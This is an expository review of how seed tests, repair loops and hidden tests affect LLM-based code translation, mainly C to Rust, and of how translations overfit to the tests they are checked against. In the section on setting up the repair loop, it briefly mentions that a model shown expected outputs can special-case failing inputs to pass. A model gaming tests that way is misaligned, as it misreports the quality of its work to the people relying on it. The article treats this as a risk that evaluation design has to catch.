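# Seed tests, iterative repair and overfitting in code translation by language models

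## Seed tests, repair loops and overfitting in code translation

Code translation converts a source program into another programming language while preserving its behaviour. Organisations use it to modernise old systems, move software between platforms and upgrade libraries. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Code Translation Techniques*, sort the approaches into rule-based tools, which apply rewriting rules that engineers wrote by hand; learned models, which pick up translation patterns from large collections of code; and, most recently, approaches built on large language models. In their tests across five languages, including Java and Python, the language models generally beat the earlier learned models at translating single methods. The language models did worse on whole classes. Many of the translated classes compiled, but far fewer behaved correctly.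 A compiler detects code that breaks the rules of its language, but checking whether a translation behaves like the source program requires testing.

Recent research has concentrated on translating C into Rust. C leaves memory management to the programmer, and a mistaken pointer can read or overwrite data that belongs to another part of the program. Attackers exploit such mistakes. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Agent Collaboration for Correctness Improvements of C to Safe Rust Translation*, cite a Microsoft figure that attributes 70% of the company's catalogued vulnerabilities to memory-safety faults. Rust's compiler rejects many unsafe uses of memory and inserts run-time checks for others. The US government has urged a move to memory-safe languages, and its defence research agency, DARPA, runs a programme called TRACTOR to translate C into Rust automatically. Hassnain (2026),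 in *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C*, found 34 C-to-Rust systems that use a language model and report a success rate from an automated check.

The rule-based tool c2rust converts C to Rust line by line. Its output keeps C's raw pointers inside blocks marked `unsafe`, where Rust's safety guarantees don't fully apply, so most of the security problem remains. Language models write idiomatic Rust, largely by replacing C's data types and library calls with Rust's own, which often introduces small differences in behaviour.

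### Tests that need no expected answer

A translation test can consist of an input alone, without the expected output that an ordinary software test includes. The test harness runs the source program and the translation on that input and compares their outputs. In ACToR, an adversarial system that Li and colleagues built at the National University of Singapore and Amazon Web Services (AWS), a test is a short record containing the input, setup and cleanup commands, and rules that remove trivial differences such as path names. "Output" covers everything a user or another program could observe: printed text, error messages, files written, and the exit code that signals success or failure. A harness that compares only exit codes will pass a translation that prints the wrong text if the exit codes match.

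In software testing, an oracle is whatever determines the correct output. Systems that write code from a description usually lack a good one. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) studies the repair of reported bugs in Python projects, where a model writes the tests used during repair based on its interpretation of the bug report, so they may be wrong. In code translation, running the source program once gives the correct output for any valid input, so problems with the tests usually come from the choice of inputs.

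Hassnain's results support this. He re-tested the published translations of eleven C-to-Rust systems and found 86 defective ones that the systems' own checks had accepted. For 81 of them, the released check had never compared the two programs on an input that exposes the defect. More than half of the 86 came from one system, VERT, whose checks ran the comparison incorrectly, so those cases should not be attributed to poorly chosen inputs. Without VERT, the count is 33 out of 38, which still supports the conclusion.

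The source program remains the oracle even where it has a bug. In one library, Hassnain counted a difference as a defect even though the Rust was right and the C was wrong, because the task was to reproduce the C. The oracle fails where the C program has undefined behaviour, for which the C standard requires no particular result. The program may crash when built with one compiler and return a plausible number when built with another, and no translation can be wrong in such cases. A valid input avoids undefined behaviour and meets any documented precondition.

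### Seed, given and hidden tests

Write *c* for the source program, *r* for the translation and *U* for the set of all valid inputs. The goal is agreement everywhere:

*r*(*t*) = *c*(*t*) for every *t* in *U*

Nobody can check this by running it. Even a program that takes one short line of text has more possible inputs than any machine could try. A translation system therefore starts from a small set of seed tests, *T0*, often written by hand, and checks something much weaker:

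*r*(*t*) = *c*(*t*) for every *t* in *T0*

Besides checking translations, seed tests can guide the model as it writes new tests. In ACToR's experiments, each program came with 15 seed tests, which showed the model the required format and prevented poor results in the first few rounds.

The system then enters a repair loop in which it compiles the translation, runs the tests, returns the failures to the model, receives a revised version and repeats. Some systems add tests during the loop. ACToR, for example, has a second agent that looks for inputs on which the two programs behave differently and adds them to the test set. The given tests, *T*, are all the tests that the loop can run, including the seeds and any added later. They are self-constructed if the translation system or its authors made them.

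Hidden tests, *H*, are tests that played no part in producing, repairing or selecting the translation. The selection condition is the one people break without noticing. If a team generates ten translations, runs them all on its hidden tests and publishes the one that scores best, it has used those tests for selection, so that score is no longer independent evidence.

A translation overfits when it passes the given tests but disagrees with the source program on some other valid input. This does not imply cheating, since a model may have tried to translate the whole program without being tested on the input that breaks it. By this definition, nearly every imperfect translation that passes its tests overfits, so it is more useful to measure how much. The usual measure is the generalization gap, the pass rate on *T* minus the pass rate on *H*. Li and colleagues use the term for the underlying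 disagreement on unseen inputs, which the difference in pass rates estimates only as well as the hidden tests allow.

### A worked example: reading a number

For example, a model might translate a C program that converts its one argument to an integer with the library function `atoi` and prints the result. The model replaces `atoi` with `str::parse`, the obvious Rust counterpart, and the Rust program stops with an error if parsing fails. The translation passes all three seed tests, which use the inputs "12", "0" and "-5".

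The two functions differ in how much of the string must be a number. The manual page *atoi(3p)* defines `atoi` as equivalent, apart from error handling, to the C function `strtol` in base 10. According to The Open Group's *strtol, strtoll* (2024), a page of the POSIX standard for Unix-like systems, `strtol` splits its input into leading white space, a part it can read as a number, and a remainder of unrecognised characters, then converts the middle part. Rust's parser requires the entire string to be a number.

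| Input | C program | First Rust version | Rust version with trimming |
|---|---|---|---|
| "12" | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| "0" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "-5" | -5 | -5 | -5 |
| " 12" | 12 | error | 12 |
| "12abc" | 12 | error | error |
| "99999999999" | undefined | error | error |

Suppose someone adds " 12" to the given tests. The loop reports a parse error to the model. Rust's documentation page for that error, *Struct ParseIntError*, lists leading or trailing white space as a possible cause and suggests calling `trim()` first. The model does so, and all four given tests pass. The repair is sensible, and a reviewer would probably approve it, but "12abc" still fails with an invalid-digit error. A faithful repair would skip leading white space, read an optional sign, read digits until the first non-digit, and ignore the rest.

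Suppose a hidden suite contains four more inputs: "7", " 8", "12abc" and "3.14" (the C program reads the last as 3). Before the repair, the translation passes three of the four given tests and one of the four hidden ones, a gap of 50 percentage points. After the repair, it passes all four given tests and two of the hidden ones. The program has improved, but the gap is still 50 points. The gap alone therefore doesn't measure quality, and a reader also needs the hidden pass rate.

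The input in the last row of the table, 99999999999, does not belong in any test suite. It does not fit in a C `int` on common systems, and *atoi(3p)* leaves the behaviour undefined when the value cannot be represented. Li and colleagues define *U* a little more broadly, excluding only inputs that trigger memory-unsafe behaviour, so their definition would include this one. Hassnain's stricter rule excludes it, and he discarded one apparent defect for this reason.

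Number parsing is a common source of defects in real translations too. Hassnain tested 149 translations from Schesch and Ernst's ACTOR, an agentic C-to-Rust translator unrelated to ACToR, and found 57 defects. About half involved reading numbers; for example, the Rust rejected the input " 12". ACTOR had counted 26 of the defective translations as correct, and 14 of those differed from the C only in how they parsed numbers. These translations had passed a benchmark's hidden tests, so even hidden tests can omit the inputs that reveal a defect.

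People make the same kind of mistake. In *Translating C To Rust* (2025), Li, Wang and colleagues asked computer-security students in 2024 to translate C programs of 322 to 536 lines into safe Rust and to write their own tests, aiming for 85% line coverage (the share of a program's lines that the tests execute). Most of the 31 translations that compiled reached 85%, and the students generally reported that their tests passed. The researchers then ran a fuzzer, which generates many unusual inputs, for an hour on each C program. None of the 31 translations matched its C program on every new input, and 27 differed on more than half of them.

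Those figures overstate the practical harm. Some of the inputs made the C program itself misbehave, and others contained text in encodings that the program's users might never supply. But all the translations also had logical differences, where both programs finished normally but printed different output. Nearly all the students had tried language models for help, so the translations were not purely human work, though most of them found the generated code error-prone.

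### Earlier evidence from program repair

Researchers met this problem a decade ago in automated program repair, where a tool edits a faulty program until its tests pass. In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015) collected 998 buggy versions of six small C programs from an introductory programming course. Each program had two independent test suites, one that the instructor wrote from the assignment and one that a tool derived from a reference solution. The researchers ran two repair tools, GenProg and TrpAutoRepair, using the instructor's tests, then ran the other suite on the patches. The median patch from either tool passed every test used to build it and 75% of the independent ones. When a program already passed most of its tests, the tools were more likely to break behaviour than to fix it. The tools searched for edits by deleting and copying existing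 code, and the reference solutions were only 13 to 24 lines long, so the 75% figure doesn't predict how a current language model would perform. The experimental design is still useful, with one suite for repair and another for evaluation, and so is the field's vocabulary. In the standard terms, given in *ComPass* (2026), a patch is plausible if it passes the tests, and correct only if it also matches what the developer intended.

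Ahmed and colleagues studied this question in language models, using 449 bug reports from Python projects and two models that are now long superseded, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. With Claude, 229 patches passed a test that the model had generated, but 50 of those (21.8%) failed the real tests. The researchers then ran a repair loop on the patches that had failed the generated test. After repair, another 22 patches passed it, but most of these, 14, still failed the real tests. The overall share of overfitting patches rose slightly, from 21.8% to 25.5% with Claude and from 33.0% to 35.9% with GPT-4o.

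Some of that failure comes from bad generated tests, which translation can avoid. In an experiment closer to the translator's situation, Ahmed and colleagues gave the loop the real tests for each bug and checked whether patches that passed them broke anything else. They did in 5.8% of cases with Claude and 11.3% with GPT-4o. This experiment also measured overfitting differently, because only the project's older tests remained to catch faults, so the drop from 25.5% does not show how much correct tests help. The experiment does show that some overfitting remains even when the tests are correct.

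Overfitting rates from other studies of repair look inconsistent because their denominators differ. *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents Through the Lens of Traceability* (2025) reports 4–5% for Agentless, the repair system that produced Ahmed and colleagues' initial patches, and 17–26% for SWE-agent, which follows a less fixed procedure. These rates are shares of all tasks with a patch, whereas Ahmed and colleagues divide by the patches that passed the generated test. Dividing their 50 failures by all 449 bug reports would lower their rate from 21.8% to 11%. In *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026), overfitting patches make up 16.38% of the faulty repairs observed.

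### Three separate problems with seed tests

People often say that a translation system "trained on its tests", and the phrase runs together problems that call for different remedies.

Seed tests influence the translation even if they are never counted in a score, because the model revises the code that failing tests point to and little prompts it to change the rest. The seed " 12", for example, led it to add `trim()` and nothing more. In the study by Smith and colleagues, repairs generalised better when they were made against a larger share of the instructor's tests, and repairs against those tests generalised better than repairs against the machine-derived ones. A translator has to manage this influence through the inputs it supplies, at the start or during the repair loop.

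Counting seed tests in the score inflates it. Suppose a translation passes all 15 of its seeds and 36 of 45 hidden tests. Its hidden pass rate is 80%, but pooling the two sets gives 51 out of 60, or 85%. With 45 seeds and 15 hidden tests, the same 80% hidden pass rate would give a pooled score of 95%. Counting the seeds affects only the reported score, not the program, so leaving them out corrects the error. Scoring on given tests is common. For five of six earlier systems that Li and colleagues compare with their own, the reported correctness came from tests that the translator had been able to use.

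Hand-written expected outputs can be wrong. A tester who assumes that "12abc" should produce an error may record "error" as the expected output. If the C program doesn't produce an error, a faithful Rust translation fails the test, and the repair loop pushes it away from the C program's behavior. Hassnain found this problem in AdaTrans, a system whose loop compares translations of short programming exercises with stored answers. For 7 of the 100 exercises he tested, the C program did not produce the stored answers, and three of the nine defective translations followed the stored answers instead of the C. Running the C program on the stored inputs would have revealed the mismatches before any repair began, whereas better seeds or stricter scoring would not have helped.

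## Choosing and writing the seed tests

A seed test for a command-line program has to run unchanged on two programs written in different languages. The adversarial system ACToR stores its test records in JSON, a plain-text format made of named fields, and runs them all with a single script. For `csplit`, a Unix utility that cuts a file into pieces at lines matching a pattern, such a record might look like this (the field names are made up):

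```
{
  "setup":   "printf 'a\\nb\\nSTOP\\nc\\n' > in.txt",
  "command": "PROGRAM in.txt /STOP/; cat xx00 xx01",
  "cleanup": "rm -f in.txt xx00 xx01",
  "mask":    ["^csplit(\\.out)?: "]
}
```

The setup command creates a four-line file. The program should split it just before the line STOP, print the size of each piece in bytes (4 and 7), and write the pieces to two files, `xx00` and `xx01`. The `cat` command then prints those files so the script can compare their contents too. Without it, a translation that printed the right sizes but wrote the wrong text would pass. Without cleanup, a Rust program that printed the right sizes but wrote no files could also pass, because `cat` would print the files left over from the C program's run.

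The mask is a regular expression, a pattern that matches text, and it removes trivial differences. In ACToR's setup, the compiled C program has a name ending in `.out` and the Rust program does not. Unix utilities usually begin error messages with their own name, so the two messages would differ even when the translation is right. Masks are worth checking, though, because a rule that deletes every digit to hide process numbers would also hide a wrong byte count.

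Li and colleagues say that a single seed is enough to show the agents this format. The others are meant to improve the first translation, which has to pass all the seeds before ACToR starts looking for further differences. In the main experiment, translations made with 15 seeds and no other tests passed 89.2% of the hidden tests.

### Where the seeds come from

Li and colleagues wrote ACToR's seed tests by hand from the C code, aiming for variety. Someone who knows a program can pick the inputs that its users depend on and cover many features with a few tests, but writing tests by hand takes time. ACToR's larger benchmark has 57 utilities that came without tests, and Li and colleagues considered it infeasible to write thorough suites for all of them.

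A project's own test suite, where one exists, is already written and may include inputs that once broke the program, but coverage varies widely. *ReCodeAgent* (Ibrahimzada, Kroening and colleagues, 2026) translated 118 open-source projects with a multi-agent system built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since replaced. In one Java project, fileupload, the developers' tests executed only 38.7% of the lines, so more than 60% of the code went unchecked even though the Python translation passed all 39 tests. Across the projects, developers' tests covered 70.8% of lines on average. ReCodeAgent then generated tests for functions they had missed, which raised the average to 85.4%.

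Many project suites also consist of unit tests, which call individual functions in the source language. A C++ unit test can't call a Rust function without a bridge between the languages, so teams often ask a model to translate the tests too. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?* (Pasternak, Langley and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the tests lose in translation. The researchers translated the code of 50 C++ projects with human-written tests into Rust. They then gave an agent each C++ project, its tests and the Rust code, and asked it to rewrite the tests in Rust. They tried Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 and Codex with GPT-5.6, both since succeeded by newer models, and Cursor with Grok 4.6.

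The test suites were scored on three measures. The first was line coverage. The second was mutation testing, which planted up to 120 small bugs in each project, such as a reversed comparison, and counted how many made a test fail. For the third, another model, Kimi K3, listed important unusual inputs for each project and checked which of them each suite included.

| Average over projects | Human C++ tests | Translated Rust tests, range over three agents |
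|---|---|---|
| Line coverage | 74.7% | 61.2–65.1% |
| Planted bugs caught | 55.9% | 48.9–51.4% |
| Edge cases covered | 34.0% | 28.7–29.7% |

Pasternak and colleagues report that the translated suites caught roughly the same share of planted bugs as the originals, although all the averages fell. Results for individual projects varied far more than the averages. The translated suites covered fewer edge cases than the originals 58% of the time, with drops of up to 45 percentage points, and caught fewer planted bugs in 55% of projects. In the worst case, the suites from all three agents lost nearly 70% of the original's ability to catch bugs.

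The 55% and 58% figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because random variation would lower the score about half the time even if translation did no harm. The Rust and C++ suites were also scored on bugs planted in different code. But the worst drops are large, and the three agents' suites scored alike on most projects, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Anyone who uses translated tests as seeds should measure each project's suite separately, because a suite can be weak even when the average is good.

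ReCodeAgent's results look better. Ibrahimzada and colleagues report that 99.3% of the assertions in its translated tests (the lines that compare an actual result with an expected one) were equivalent to the originals. However, the two studies used different projects and language pairs, and comparing assertions is a different measure from checking whether tests catch planted bugs. The pass rates also leave some doubt about ReCodeAgent's translated tests. Its translated code passed 98.1% of 1,484 developer tests when ReCodeAgent translated the tests itself, but the rate works out at 93.1% on versions of the same tests that people had checked. Some of the human-checked versions also contained translation errors, so the gap doesn't measure ReCodeAgent's mistakes alone.

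A record like the `csplit` one avoids the problem because it runs unchanged on both programs. If a program has a command line, turning the project's unit tests into such records is safer than translating them. For a library, a team can write a small driver program in each language that reads an input, calls the function and prints the result. The drivers also need checking, but there are far fewer drivers than tests.

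A language model can also generate the seeds. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *HELO-APR* while building training data for program-repair models. A model proposed varied inputs for each C++ program, and the system ran the program on them and recorded the outputs. It kept only test suites that covered at least 90% of the program's lines and at least 90% of its branches, the possible outcomes of its decisions. This filter suits a dataset because its builders can drop any program that falls short, but a team that has to translate a particular program must find out why the remaining lines didn't run.

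When Pasternak and colleagues asked the same three agents to write tests from scratch for 240 projects in Python, C++ and Rust, the agents' suites caught 72% to 82% of planted bugs on average, against 62.5% for the human-written suites. The gap narrowed on larger projects, where Codex roughly matched the human suites. Part of the agents' advantage came from writing more tests. Each of Claude Code's tests covered 2.2 lines of the program, compared with 8.5 for a human-written test and 11.6 for one of Codex's. A seed set may hold only 15 tests, so generated seed tests may not have the same advantage.

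Generated tests are risky because their expected outputs may be wrong. Pasternak and colleagues also had agents write tests from the translated Rust code alone, and these suites nearly always matched or beat the translated ones. They could still be worthless for checking a translation, because an agent that reads only the Rust may mistake a translation error for the intended behaviour. The resulting test would still catch planted bugs. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) cites evidence that models shown faulty code tend to write expected outputs that match what the code does. In that study, a model wrote new expected outputs for the generated inputs from a description of the task. A translation team can get expected outputs more easily by running the generated inputs on the source program.

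### How many seeds to write

To test the effect of the number of seeds, Li and colleagues ran ACToR with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on six Unix utilities, once with 15 seeds per program and once with a single seed. They kept the other settings the same. The final translations passed 94.9% of the 492 hidden tests with one seed and 98.2% with 15, a difference of about 16 tests. The extra seeds added 6% to the cost of running the models, or roughly $12 for the six programs, not counting the work of writing 84 more tests.

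Part of the gain may be due to chance. In a separate stability check, three runs with 15 seeds averaged 97.0%, which would reduce the advantage to about two percentage points. Results for a single program typically varied by 1.9 points between runs (one standard deviation), and a total over six programs should vary less. Some advantage is therefore likely, but its size is uncertain because Li and colleagues give only one result for the single-seed setting.

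The experiment also changed the total number of tests. ACToR adds 30 tests per program during translation by default, so the single-seed run would end with 31 given tests per program and the 15-seed run with 45. In a further run with 15 seeds but only ten added tests, the translations passed 94.7% of the hidden tests, almost the same as with one seed and 30 added tests. Hand-written seeds may therefore help mainly by increasing the number of tests, in which case tests added by the loop could help as much.

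The experiment doesn't establish how many seed tests other projects need, because it compared only two seed counts on six single-threaded command-line tools of 303 to 528 lines. We can't tell from it whether five seeds would have done as well, or which of the 15 mattered. A program with dozens of options probably needs more than 15. Extra seeds add little to the running cost, so it makes more sense to write at least one for each main feature than to aim for 15.

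### When the same people write the seeds and the hidden tests

Hand-written seeds can bias an evaluation. People test the behaviour they understand, so if the same people write the seeds and the hidden tests, both sets will have the same gaps. If a program accepts ten kinds of input and the person writing both sets thinks of only seven, a translation that fails on the other three can still pass every hidden test.

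The earlier student study by Li and colleagues, whose team overlaps with ACToR's, suggests that different people often miss the same things. For the utility `test`, nearly all the students' translations failed on about the same half of the fuzzer's inputs. For the compression library shoco, they shared failures on about 38%. Yet every translation of a given program passed a large fraction of the students' own tests. When the researchers examined inputs that every translation failed, the cause was often a detail of a C library call that is tedious to reproduce in Rust. Some of the fuzzer's inputs made the C program itself misbehave, but even allowing for those, having a second person write the hidden tests is only a partial remedy, because that person may overlook the same library details.

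ACToR's evaluation is open to this kind of bias. Its six programs all come from the student study, so the researchers already knew where human translators tend to go wrong. In describing their benchmarks and settings, Li and colleagues say they wrote both the seeds and the hidden tests by hand. They don't say there that the two sets are disjoint, or that different people wrote them.

If the sets overlapped, the effect on the seed-count experiment would probably be modest. At worst, all 84 extra seeds would be among the 492 hidden tests. The single-seed run failed about 25 hidden tests, and if those failures were spread evenly, about four would fall among the 84. Overlap would then account for about four of the 16 additional passes, or more if the seeds were unusually hard inputs. Shared authorship is a bigger worry for the 98.2% figure, because neither set would include a kind of input that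 its author never considered. Shared authorship matters less when Li and colleagues compare ACToR with their baseline methods, since all the methods started from the same seeds.

Adjusting prompts or seeds until the pass rate on hidden tests rises is also a form of selection, even if no model saw those tests. Li and colleagues compared settings on the hidden tests of the six programs, then applied the setting they chose to the 57 other utilities. The selection probably did little harm, because they chose the setting for its balance of cost and performance, even though more tests or more rounds scored higher, and because the 57 utilities played no part in the choice.

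The practical precaution is to record who wrote each seed and what material they worked from, and to have someone who has not seen the seeds write the hidden suite. If one person has to write both, readers can at least use the record to judge how independent the hidden tests are.

### Checking a seed set

A team can check its seeds before any translation exists, because the checks need only the source program. For C, the coverage tool gcov shows which lines the seeds execute. Lines that never run often belong to an option or an error case that has no seed. Teams that leave test writing to an agent should measure coverage themselves. Pasternak and colleagues examined 675 test-writing runs by Codex with GPT-5.6 and found no attempt to measure coverage in 55.7% of them.

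It also helps to compile the C program at two optimisation levels and discard any seed whose output differs between them, which is often a sign of undefined behaviour. ACToR applies this check to the tests its agents add.

High coverage doesn't show that the seeds are good enough. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026) tested models on writing post-conditions, which are formal statements of what must hold after a function finishes. The answers were checked first with hand-written tests that had full branch coverage, then with additional, automatically generated tests. Of the answers by Claude 3.7, an older model, that passed the hand-written tests, 32 (9.6%) turned out to be wrong. The same weakness affects seeds for translation, although the study didn't cover that task. In the earlier example of a program that reads a number with `atoi`, the single seed "12" executes every line, but the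 behaviour that the translation gets wrong is inside the C library, which coverage of the program's own code doesn't measure.

For mutation testing, the team plants small bugs in copies of the C program and runs the seeds on each copy. If every output matches the original program's, the seeds have missed that bug, unless the change makes no difference to behaviour. Standard tools reverse comparisons, swap plus and minus, or alter constants, but the `atoi` program has almost nothing like that to change, so a few handwritten bugs that resemble translation mistakes are worth adding. One such bug would replace `atoi` with a stricter function that rejects any text after the digits, which the seeds "12", "0" and "-5" would all miss.

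The remaining check is a list of the kinds of input that the program accepts, with a note of which ones have a seed. The program's documentation and the manual pages of the library functions it calls are better starting points than the existing tests. Pasternak and colleagues had a model draw up such a list for each project from its public functions, which is a cheap way to get a first draft. For the `atoi` program, the list might look like this:

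| Kind of input | Example | C output | Among the three seeds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits only | "12" | 12 | yes |
| Minus sign | "-5" | -5 | yes |
| Plus sign | "+5" | 5 | no |
| Leading white space | " 12" | 12 | no |
| Digits, then other text | "12abc" | 12 | no |
| No digits | "abc" | 0 | no |
| Empty string | "" | 0 | no |
| Too large for an `int` | "99999999999" | undefined | leave out |

The first Rust version in that example handles the plus sign but fails on the four other kinds of valid input that have no seed. A program that reads files needs further entries, such as an empty file, a missing file, a last line without a newline, and bytes that are not valid UTF-8, the text encoding that Rust's strings require. The team can add a seed for each gap. They can also give the list, without the seeds, to whoever writes the hidden suite, so that the hidden tests cover the same kinds of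 input with different examples.

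## Repairing a translation against the tests

A repair loop revises the first translation until it passes every given test or runs out of attempts. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AdaTrans*, describe such a loop for short C programs that solve programming-contest problems. In outline it works like this:

```
r = translate(c)
repeat up to 20 times:
    errors = compile(r)
    if there are none:  errors = run_tests(r, T)
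    if there are none:  return r
    if this kind of error has now come up four times in a row:
        r = translate(c)              # start again from the C program
    else:
        r = revise(c, r, errors)
return failure
```

Here `translate` asks the model for a Rust version of the C program *c*, and `revise` sends it the current version with the errors and asks for a better one. If *r*₀ is the first translation and *r*ₖ the version after *k* further attempts, the loop returns the version numbered

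*k*\* = min { *k* ≥ 0 : *r*ₖ compiles, and *r*ₖ(*t*) = *c*(*t*) for every *t* in *T* }

Only the given tests *T* appear in this condition, so the loop stops just as readily at a translation that fails on other inputs.

### From an error to a new candidate

Compilation comes first because a program that doesn't compile can't run any tests. *SafeTrans* (Farrukh, Coskun and colleagues, 2026) gives the model up to five attempts to fix the program using the Rust compiler's messages. If one of eight common errors remains, the model gets up to five more attempts, with an explanation of the Rust rule it has broken and short examples of wrong and corrected code. For instance, Rust variables can't change their value unless the programmer marks them `mut`, a rule that C programmers and models imitating C often forget.

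Code that compiles can still crash, run forever or print the wrong output. *CodeTransBenchmark* (Kowalczuk, Weißl and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing translation and repair, bases the repair prompt on the type of failure. The prompt includes the error trace after a crash, or the failing inputs with the expected and actual outputs after a wrong answer. Both prompts also contain the source program and the faulty translation.

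The comparison of outputs has to be as strict as the program's users need. AdaTrans collapses all white space before comparing, which is harmless for contest answers but would hide a misaligned column in a report. *SEDCoT* (Entin, Gu and colleagues, 2026), which translates the old business language COBOL into C, counts extra spaces and leading zeros as failures.

Liu and colleagues also use the type of error to set the model's temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into its output.

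| Type of error | Example | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax and names | missing semicolon | 0.1 |
| Memory and ownership | a reference that outlives its data | 0.5 |
| Behaviour | crash or wrong output | 1.2 |
| Anything else | error inside an external macro | 1.0 |

The reasoning is that a missing semicolon has one obvious fix, whereas a wrong answer may require the model to rework part of the program. But at high temperatures, an attempt to fix the program's behaviour can also break code that used to compile.

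When the same type of error occurs four times in a row, AdaTrans discards the Rust code and translates the C program again from scratch. On one contest problem, which counts certain rearrangements of a string of digits, the Rust versions kept mixing incompatible integer types and producing the same compiler error. The second restart produced a different design that used function parameters instead of global variables, and it passed the tests after one more revision. None of 200 independent translations of that problem, made without repair, was correct.

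Restarts seem to help. AdaTrans restarted on 16 of its 104 problems and eventually solved 14 of those 16. It solved 84.6% of the 104 problems with its standard rule for when to restart, 73.1% when it restarted sooner, 69.2% when it waited longer and 67.3% when it never restarted. The differences are probably smaller than these figures suggest, because 84.6% is the best result from three runs with the standard rule, which averaged 81.1%, while each alternative had only one run.

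### Narrowing a failure down

A failing input may contain hundreds of characters, only one of which causes the failure. Delta debugging finds the part that matters automatically. It removes a piece of the input and runs the original program and its translation again. If their outputs still differ, it keeps the shorter input. Otherwise, it puts the piece back and tries another. It stops when it can't remove anything more. In one of Entin and colleagues' examples, a translated program that should read two numbers seemed to work on "10 2". Delta debugging produced the failing input "1", which made it clear that the program never read the second number and was using whatever was in memory.

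The shortest failing input can also point to the wrong bug. Suppose the `atoi` translation from the earlier example already trims white space and someone tests it on "12 apples". The C program prints 12 and the Rust program reports an error. Delta debugging could shorten this input to the empty string, for which C prints 0 and Rust still reports an error. A model that sees only the empty string might make the program print 0 whenever parsing fails. That would fix the empty string, but "12 apples" would then print 0 instead of 12. If the reduction had to preserve both programs' outputs, it would stop at something like "12a", which shows that the Rust program fails when text follows the number.

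Entin and colleagues recognised this danger, so their system shows the model the full failing inputs in the first two rounds and the shortened ones only in the third. They tested four models, all since superseded, on 319 COBOL programs. The table gives the average share of 500 separate test inputs on which a translation matched the COBOL program.

| Stage | Gemma 3 | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.3 | Qwen 2.5 Coder |
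|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compilation errors fixed | 31.5% | 41.4% | 38.4% | 34.9% |
| After round 1 | 46.0% | 59.0% | 47.2% | 47.9% |
| After round 2 | 47.1% | 60.3% | 51.0% | 52.5% |
| After round 3, full inputs | 47.5% | 58.6% | 52.0% | 56.8% |
| After round 3, shortened inputs | 57.9% | 71.8% | 60.7% | 66.8% |

The first round of repair helped a lot and the second only a little. A third round with full inputs did little for most models and made GPT-4o mini's translations slightly worse. With shortened inputs, every model scored 9 to 13 points higher than with full ones. The last prompt also includes advice to handle input robustly and initialise variables, which may account for some of the gain because many of the 500 test inputs are malformed.

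### Choices in setting up the loop

The first choice is how much to tell the model about a failed test. Seeing the expected output helps the model find the fault, but also lets it write a special case that prints the right answer for that input alone. Hiding the expected output does little to prevent this if the model can run the source program. A reasonable approach is therefore to show expected outputs for the given tests and rely on hidden tests to catch special cases. The repair loop should receive no information about the hidden tests, including how many passed.

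Showing every failure can make the prompt too long. Kowalczuk and colleagues skip the repair if the prompt won't fit in the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. Entin and colleagues remove duplicates from the shortened inputs, which uses the space better because many failures often have the same cause. No matter how few failures the prompt includes, the system should rerun all the given tests after each revision, because a fix for one input can break another.

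More rounds bring diminishing returns. Weiss, Hecking-Harbusch and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering*, studied this at Bosch, the engineering company, using 50 C files, 30 of them from its own automotive software. With GPT-4o mini, at least one of five independent runs succeeded 69% of the time with no feedback, 78% with one round and 79% with up to four. They suggest that after the first round, it is often more efficient to start a new translation than to keep repairing the old one. AdaTrans needed 5.5 iterations per problem on average, though that includes problems that used all 20.

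If the loop runs out of rounds, the system can keep the last candidate or the best one. Entin and colleagues keep the version that passed the most given tests, and if a revision doesn't compile, they return to the last one that did. AdaTrans keeps the last candidate. In the run that Liu and colleagues analysed, four problems ended with code that didn't compile even though earlier versions had. Keeping the best version avoids such losses without extra work, but its pass rate on the given tests will overstate its quality, because the system used that rate to select it.

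### What repair gains

All four systems did considerably better with repair than without it. For two of them, the improvement was measured with the same tests that had guided the repair.

| System and model | Without test feedback | With repair | Tests in the loop | Tests behind the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaTrans (Liu and colleagues), GPT-4o mini | 25.2% of programs | 81.1% | 2–3 examples per program | 10–200 separate inputs per program |
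| SEDCoT (Entin and colleagues), GPT-4o mini | 41.4% of test inputs | 71.8% | generated tests | 500 separate inputs per program |
| SafeTrans (Farrukh and colleagues), GPT-4o | 54% of programs | 80% | tests supplied with the programs | the same tests |
| Bosch's system (Weiss and colleagues), GPT-4o mini | 69% of files, best of five runs | 79% | differential fuzzing | the same check |

The rows aren't comparable with one another, because the programs, the measures and the strictness of the tests all differ.

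SafeTrans translated 2,653 C programs from CodeNet, a public collection of solutions to programming problems. A translation counted as correct if it passed all of CodeNet's tests for that program, and the loop used the same tests to repair translations. The tests execute about 87% of the C programs' lines on average, but the 80% is still only a pass rate on those tests. Farrukh, Coskun and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 preprint of *SafeTrans* that a faulty translation can pass testing.

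Overfitting to the tests is a smaller risk for some of the 26-point improvement than for the rest. GPT-4o's first attempt failed to compile for 558 programs. The repair loop got 522 of them to compile, and 43.4% of those, about 227 programs, passed the tests. Fixing compilation errors can therefore explain at most about ten of the 26 points. The remaining points came from rounds in which the model saw failures on the same tests used for scoring. There are no hidden tests to show how many of those repairs would work on other inputs.

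Bosch's system checked each translation by differential fuzzing, which ran the original and translated programs on generated inputs for a set time. A translation succeeded if the fuzzer found no difference. Because the fuzzer searches for inputs instead of replaying a fixed list, a translation that special-cases inputs from earlier rounds is less likely to pass. But the loop still stopped at the first translation that passed, and Weiss and colleagues didn't test the accepted translations any other way.

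Feedback also narrowed the differences between models. On a single run without feedback, GPT-4o mini succeeded about 50% more often than Phi-4, a small open model from Microsoft. With feedback, this advantage fell to 13%. The first round of feedback improved the results of two newer models, o3-mini and GPT-5 mini, by about 20%, so the benefit isn't limited to weaker models.

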